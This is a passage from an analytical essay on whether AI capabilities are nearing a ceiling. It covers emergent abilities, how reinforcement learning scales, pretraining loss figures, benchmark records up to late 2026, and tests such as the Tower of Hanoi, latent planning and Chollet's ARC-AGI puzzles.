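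### Why lower error does not translate directly into abilities

Lower loss generally goes with better performance. Chinchilla, for example, had a lower loss than Gopher and higher scores. But loss is an average over all text, which isn't enough to tell whether a model will be able to do a specific task, and attempts to predict this have been contentious.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models performed at about the level of chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On MMLU, for example, models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while the largest ones did far better. If abilities really appear this way, developers could not predict a large model's abilities from small models, even if loss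 falls smoothly with scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring usually creates the jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and only a perfect answer counts. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 98% it scores 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays low and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were close to correct, the jump in GPT-3's results became a smooth rise. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that strict scoring disguises gradual progress.

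The reply convincingly explains many of the jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program cares about the all-or-nothing score. Predicting that score from small models requires choosing the right smooth measure of the underlying skill and knowing how far it would rise, and neither can be determined from the loss.

The loss averages over all tokens, so it can barely change when a model learns a new ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from guessing among ten digits to always being right. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0002, which no scaling experiment could distinguish from noise. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models as small as theirs, and that predicting them from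 small experiments is an important open problem. Predictions can also get the direction of change wrong. On the Hindsight Neglect task, accuracy fell as models got larger, until GPT-4.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The curves above all describe pretraining. Experiments on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and on longer reasoning are much newer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025), for Epoch AI, that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, but made each use of the model much more expensive.

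Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but the gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute to answer, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

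Ord's more important point is that reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times over while adding little to the total. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. If it takes as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. If reinforcement learning now rivals pretraining, as Genewein and colleagues report, the leading companies probably can't keep multiplying it without greatly increasing total compute. On Ord's account, the rapid gains of the first reasoning models were partly a one-time event and can't be extrapolated.

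The slope is the weaker part of the argument. It comes from one company's models on one competition, and the charts had no figures on their compute axes, so Ord had to infer the scale. A score that can't go above 100% is also a poor measure of returns near the top. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once but for longer reasoning with every question. If a question costs one cent at 20% accuracy, a hundredfold increase in reasoning makes it cost a dollar, and a company that answers billions of questions may prefer to pay for even very inefficient training. These objections don't affect the point about cost, which only requires that reinforcement learning is no longer cheap compared with pretraining.

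Controlled experiments can test whether another recipe would have a better slope. The largest early one is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau, and that they could predict the results of much longer runs from runs of modest length. Different recipes reached different plateaus, and some changes only made performance rise faster.

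In these experiments, a model trained on a fixed set of problems stopped improving before it could solve all of them, and more compute with the same recipe would not have helped much. In pretraining, by contrast, the fitted curves approach a floor set by the text itself. The ceiling in these experiments applies only to one starting model, one set of problems and one recipe, and a developer who changes any of these gets a new curve. Gundlach and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the newer developments whose gains may depend on scale, but they did not test it, so it isn't yet possible to give it an exponent comparable to those for pretraining.

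## The record of models since GPT-4

The models that companies released after March 2023 provide actual results to compare with the previous section's forecasts, which were based on small models. If GPT-4 had been just short of the limit of current methods, its successors should have been only slightly better, however much their developers spent. In late 2024, many people thought this was happening.

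### The plateau reports of November 2024

OpenAI was then preparing a successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Orion outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that Orion was weak at some tasks, including programming. A Bloomberg article, reprinted by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, reported that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped and, citing three people, that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own laboratory, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* covered all three reports.

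The reporters heard that developers were struggling to find high-quality human writing they had not already used, and two people blamed Orion's weak programming partly on a lack of code to train on. Modest improvements might also not justify the cost of a larger model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" in a Bloomberg passage that Willison (2024) quoted, and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would.

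There was less independent evidence for a slowdown than the number of articles suggests. Chang and Ke, in the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia, and Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* both drew on the same few original stories. Most of the sources for those stories were anonymous, and they were comparing a model with their companies' hopes for it. The conclusion still spread quickly. By January 2025, Caputo (2025) was warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around the scale of pretraining just as that approach might be reaching its limits.

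OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed set of code from its own software, which it keeps out of the training text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives about 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The probability that the models gave to a typical correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 42%.

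The second step is less than half as large as the first, so The Information's sources were right about its size. A smaller step doesn't by itself show that models are near a limit, because on the scaling curves each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before.

### GPT-4.5 and the models that overtook it

The losses are more useful when compared with a measure of ability. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares Anthropic's version with the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws.

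GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index, and GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss, scores 137. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scores 142.5, and its successor, o3, scores 149, although their losses (0.904 and 0.902) are almost the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI therefore gained about 22 points with hardly any improvement in how well its models predict text, compared with ten from GPT-4.5's better pretraining.

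Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its revised version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 in Anthropic's units, while their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, but it is still a loose one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and they used more compute on each answer. The index scores can't separate the effects of these changes, but they do show that a finished model's ability can rise a long way while its pretraining stays the same.

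GPT-4.5 did not meet its makers' hopes for what small gains in loss would do. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises the team's view that pretraining is a kind of compression, and that even a slight improvement in it can change a model's behaviour disproportionately. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, but in early 2025 reasoning models gave companies more ability for their money.

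OpenAI seems to have drawn that conclusion. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was stronger than GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less training compute, according to the Epoch AI estimate in the first section. An advance therefore doesn't always need a larger final training run. OpenAI's choice shows only that it expected extra compute to help most in reinforcement learning, which still used little compute at the time. It isn't evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working.

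### Three measures of ability

The table shows three measures from GPT-4, or from the launch of the test, to the latest scores. It also includes Anthropic's version of the index because that version covers the November 2026 models. Scores on Anthropic's version are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's.

| Measure | First score | 2025 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 150 (GPT-5, August) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
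| Anthropic's version of the index | 127 (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 149 (o3, April) | 179.4 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | 214 minutes (GPT-5) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (best model at launch, July 2025) | | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, opens with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is how long the tasks take skilled people, not how long the model worked on them.

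In 2026, METR had too few very long tasks to measure the longest horizons well. It calls results above 16 hours unreliable, so the last figure in its row is only a lower bound. After revising its task set in January 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March it corrected an error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The table's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 predate that correction. These problems don't change the size of the gain much, since GPT-5's horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's.

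FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4, its hardest part, consists of research-level problems. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private to keep them out of training data. In June 2026 it corrected errors in 42% of the whole collection and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores in the table are for slightly different tests. The errors can't explain the rise, because even if the same share of Tier 4 had been faulty and every faulty problem had rejected a correct answer, a model that could solve everything would have scored 58% before the corrections. GPT-6 Astra later solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

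Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released leading models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software test, compared with 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Fable 5.2 also ranked first on an independent index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, and an unreleased Claude model that Anthropic uses internally scores 186.3.

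It is less certain that progress has sped up than that it has continued. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that the models of 2024 and 2025 fit a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold rise each year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, suggests, much as Ord does for the first reasoning models, that this speedup was a one-time effect of scaling up reinforcement learning. Horizons would then return to the old pace, less than a year ahead of the earlier trend.

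METR can't measure the newest models' horizons properly, so its data can't test this prediction. Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown so far. It rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But this does not refute the one-time explanation, because pretraining had begun to improve quickly again in the meantime.

### What happened to pretraining

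The scores above show that current methods as a whole did not hit a ceiling just above GPT-4. Pretraining alone may still have stalled, and for a long time OpenAI's loss figures made it look as though it had. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

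The loss then fell steeply. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by the end of November reached 0.732. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra is almost twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The flat stretch of nearly three years at the leading company was therefore not a ceiling, though someone who had seen the curve only up to the end of 2025 could easily have mistaken it for one.

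The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the bend has a mundane explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on computers that were already available. Pachocki's account is compatible with this. He credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only to a smaller extent to automation, though AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

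Anthropic's loss curve supports the idea that the bend is mainly in OpenAI's curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts, lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026, and the models released after that continued at almost the same rate. Including the best unreleased model, at 0.225, raises the recent rate to about 0.043 a year, which is double the earlier rate, whereas OpenAI's rate rose sevenfold. The change is milder than the sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in 2026.

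Some of OpenAI's flat stretch, or of the fall after it, may also come from the way it measures. thezvi suggests that nobody may have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to guess, and a better model could show the same loss per token. OpenAI's test set is also small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though thezvi doubts this. The test set contains only code, so a developer who puts more code into the training mix will lower this loss without necessarily improving the model's predictions of anything else.

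Even if we take the losses at face value, they do not show whether the improvement came from larger training runs or better methods, because they are plotted against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats them as confirmation of his title's claim, but adds that he would like to see the same plot against training compute.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵, so those models used at most ten times GPT-4's compute, and possibly less than three times. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the gains. At Anthropic, pretraining improved substantially without an enormous increase in scale. This is encouraging about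 pretraining with better methods, but it is little evidence of what GPT-4's own recipe would have achieved with a hundred times the compute. Finding out would require keeping the recipe fixed and enlarging only the run, and no company has published such an experiment at this scale.

The relationship between loss and ability has also been unsteady. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026 without a comparable speed-up in the ECI. The index may lag because post-training takes time to catch up, or code may have become easier to predict without the models becoming much more able. Pachocki argues that as the loss nears its unknown floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening loss curve will not be good evidence that ability is nearing a ceiling.

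### How far to trust the scores

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the scales themselves. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. People also design benchmarks partly around the models they want to test. The ECI and the time horizon might both have sped up in 2024 because they share a fault, in which case neither confirms the other. These problems are a good reason to be careful about claims of acceleration. They matter less for whether models are nearing a ceiling, because a model that reliably solves problems its predecessors could not is better on any scale.

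A model might also score well because its training text contained the questions or close copies of them. Private problems reduce this risk, and open problems remove it, because nobody has written down the solutions. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when, by Pachocki's account, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. This is OpenAI's description of its own model, but mathematicians can check the proofs.

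Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with one harness and 99.9% with another. This makes comparisons between companies especially unreliable. When Anthropic calculated its index, it ran Claude in the best configuration it had and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so the three-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may not reflect any real difference between the models. Better harnesses may also account for some of the improvement since GPT-4, but they can't account for all of it, because newer models are better at predicting text, which harnesses don't affect.

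The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI examined four measures for signs of acceleration, and three sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions, which may explain the difference. A computer can check WeirdML's answers, so faster progress seems to depend on how closely a task resembles the training, not just on whether its answers can be checked. A single straight line fitted the whole WeirdML record best, so models kept improving there at their old pace. The case for a ceiling is stronger for writing, where Majumdar found stalled benchmarks.

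Better scores might also have come from spending more and more on each answer, which would make the progress real but unsustainable. Ord's estimates for o1 in the previous section partly support this worry. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite, and one of its readers proposed checking this by seeing whether the cost of running METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

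Prices offer a cruder check. In November 2026 OpenAI charged 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, and Anthropic also cut its price when it released Claude Fable 5.2. A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. Since both models have the same price per token, FORSMILE suggests that the saving may come from using fewer tokens or from the conditions of the test, which OpenAI chose. The claim is weak evidence about how the two models compare, but it does suggest that the cost of a given score can vary greatly between models of similar ability.

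### Naam's reading of OpenAI's own tasks

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, looks at what happens when people use the models for real work. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures, from January to July, for how often its systems completed research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Naam read these figures as flat. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. Google DeepMind had by then released similar data for a single period.

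Naam estimates that OpenAI's systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. OpenAI's figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tools that failed. An extrapolation from METR's tests and the ECI gives a horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's. In his newer essay he no longer describes OpenAI's figures as flat, but he finds that the horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the same extrapolations imply, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is therefore widening.

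The size of the gap matters less than the growth rate. METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which could account for much of the factor of 33. Naam himself points out that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, so a horizon that doubled every few months would close it within a few years. His case therefore depends on the growth rate, for which the evidence is weakest, covering about five months at one company. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the systems, and if they hand over harder or vaguer work as the models improve, the success rate can stay level while ability rises. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether this happened.

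If Naam is right, benchmarks overstate how much of a researcher's work current methods can do, and the practical ceiling for that work may be closer than the index suggests. That ceiling would still be above GPT-4's level. Dividing Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon by his factor of 33 gives about half an hour, eight times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. Messy real work would presumably have shortened GPT-4's horizon too.

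## Tests of abilities that language models were said to lack

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly measure work that developers want models to do well. Critics of current methods instead choose one ability that they think the methods can't supply, design a task that needs that ability and little else, and make it harder step by step until the models fail. If current methods have a limit in principle, tests like these are a good way to look for it.

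### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems that chain many simple operations, such as long multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers got longer.

To test whether the models only lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, which covered most of the possible questions up to a certain size. It then answered new questions of those sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Adding worked solutions to the training examples didn't change this, and neither did extending the training to 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. Wrong answers often had the right first and last digits. A model can get the last digit of a product from the last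 digits of the two factors, and can usually guess the first digit in a similar way, without doing the full multiplication. They concluded that transformers match parts of a problem to parts they have seen in training, and that fixing this would take fundamental innovations.

That conclusion fits GPT-3 trained in this way, but it is less certain as a claim about the method. Fine-tuning taught the model to imitate worked solutions of a certain size. More than a year later, OpenAI's first reasoning model brought into use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which strengthens any working that ends in the right answer. Assistants can now write and run a short program for a long multiplication. This solves the user's problem but doesn't show that the network has learned to multiply, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

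By 2025, reasoning models routinely wrote out long chains of working. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of them on four puzzles whose size could be adjusted. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

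On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at eight (255 moves). The models wrote shorter chains of reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. Even with the solution procedure in the prompt, they failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental barriers.

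Critics objected that some of the puzzles were impossible to pass. A list of moves for 15 disks has 32,767 entries, and a limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two tokens for each. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models instead wrote a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the river crossings had no solution, because six or more pairs can never get across under these rules in a boat for three.

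Both objections are correct, but they explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. With eight disks, the budget allows about 250 tokens per move. Three pairs can cross the river in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at that too, often making an illegal move after about four correct ones.

A small rate of slips explains more. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, it completes 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, 127 moves in 28%, and 255 moves in 8%. A score that counts only perfect solutions then appears to collapse suddenly, as in the arithmetic examples that Schaeffer and colleagues used against emergent abilities. Slips would also explain why the written procedure did not help, since knowing the next move doesn't prevent a copying error. But a constant slip rate cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50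 with twelve, or why it did so badly on the short river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains many solved Towers of Hanoi and few large river crossings. That agrees with *Faith and Fate*. The more lasting part of the result is that in early 2025, a model's success depended on a puzzle's familiarity as well as its difficulty.

### Planning without writing

A model that writes down its steps can check and reuse them, but a model that answers at once has to do all its planning in a single pass through the network, which in theory limits how many steps it can plan. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps models can learn to plan without writing them down.

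Their task uses a diagram in which several chains of equal length start from one central point. The model receives the list of links and the name of the point at the far end of one chain, and must name the first point after the center on that chain. All the chains look alike, so a model can beat guessing only by tracing the right chain link by link before it answers. In each training run, Xu and colleagues used chains of a single length and gave no credit for partial progress, which stopped the model from learning short chains first and building up to longer ones.

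A tiny transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned three-step chains but not four-step ones, and adding layers didn't help. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, managed five steps. OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues switched off its reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt, and it reached seven steps. These figures are generous, because they counted a length as within reach if a model did detectably better than chance on it, even by a small margin.

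Models that had learned shorter chains could then handle chains of up to eight steps, although training directly on six or more taught them nothing. Earlier work had also shown that a small transformer can plan at least 15 steps in one pass if its training mixes short and long problems. So the network can represent deeper plans, but training on final answers alone fails to find them. The theorems about single-pass transformers leave open whether training finds the computations that a network could in principle perform, and these results partly answer that question.

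The limitation may be less severe for real models. Ordinary text contains problems of every length, so pretraining may provide some of the gradual progression in length that Xu and colleagues deliberately removed. The difficulty also disappeared when the researchers taught models to write out the trace from the end of the chain to the centre. These models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

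Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning differently and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They looked for internal signs that Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had already chosen a later word. In the models that planned, an internal feature for a word such as "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability grew with model size. When completing rhyming couplets, models often chose the rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The two studies are compatible, because a larger model seems better at representing a future word internally but can plan only a few more steps without writing them down.

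Xu and colleagues see a benefit in this for safety, because people can read a plan that a model has to write out.

### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and argued that his field should measure that instead of skill at particular tasks. Developers can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough training data or hand-written rules, as they had done for the board game Go, so a high score on one task is weak evidence of intelligence. He concluded that a test of intelligence should contain tasks the system has never seen and require only knowledge that every test taker already has.

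His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The test taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rules rely on basic ideas about objects and shapes, and people need about 30 seconds per puzzle.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that computers scored below 20% for five years, until the best entry in a public competition reached 55.5% in 2024. Much of the improvement came from test-time training, a technique that adjusts a model's parameters on each new puzzle before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models without extended reasoning did poorly at every size, and still did in March 2026. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, regards OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as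 the breakthrough. By July 2026, the Foundation had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

On this evidence, Chollet was right that enlarging a pretrained model would not be enough. Whether ARC-AGI-1 showed a limit of "current methods" depends on whether the term includes reasoning. More than six years of scaling did not remove the limit for pretraining alone, but it disappeared within about two years of the first reasoning models.

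ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters, under the contest's tight limits on computing. Larger commercial models also improved quickly, but the Foundation suspects that their developers trained them on similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that the number 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC puzzles use this code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. A developer can also generate millions of new puzzles, have a model solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the correct ones. By Chollet's definition, skill gained from such training is not evidence of intelligence.

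### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the Foundation built 135 small games. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and accepts a few kinds of action. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. The Foundation keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that an average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

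The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful person takes divided by the number the model takes, squared. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. When the test was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra did far better, though its score depended on which of two harnesses it used. The harnesses show the model the same games and differ mainly in what they let it remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each move the model had to work out the game again from a list of past actions and its own short notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters,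 the harness also deleted its oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary.

| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | private | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
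| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model did far better with its memory intact and its reasoning setting at "none" than with maximum reasoning and a poor memory. The first setup also cost less to run.

The Foundation had good reasons to keep its first harness simple. If researchers write strategies for particular games into a harness, the score measures their ingenuity. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. But OpenAI trains its models to work with its settings, which contain nothing about the games. Removing those settings tests a model in conditions that its developer never prepared it for. ARC Prize now reports results with and without the settings. The standard harness, which omits them, gives a fair comparison between companies, while the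 result with them comes closer to what the model can do.

The change of harness doesn't account for the whole rise. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that TNW's own earlier coverage made the same comparison.

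ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded each game's rules and objects in a compact notation it invented as it played. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted.

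ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent, because the test's games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Outsiders also cannot rule out that OpenAI trained it on large numbers of invented games. Even so, in less than six months the test stopped showing the gap between models and people that its designers had built it to expose.

### Patel's million-fold gap

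In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that such successes hide a weakness in how models learn. His essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is the top of the range his figures give, from about 50,000 to about a million.

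Patel finds the same gap after pretraining. A company that wants a model to learn a new office skill pays hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, while a graduate can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times. He concludes that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, and that models' ability to learn has improved little.

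The usual reply is that people inherit the results of billions of years of evolutionary trial and error. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution might have supplied a good learning procedure, but the genome has no room for a trained model. This is a good argument against the idea that people are born with the equivalent of a pretrained network. But Patel thereby concedes that the starting point matters, and a small amount of inherited structure could save a learner a great deal of data.

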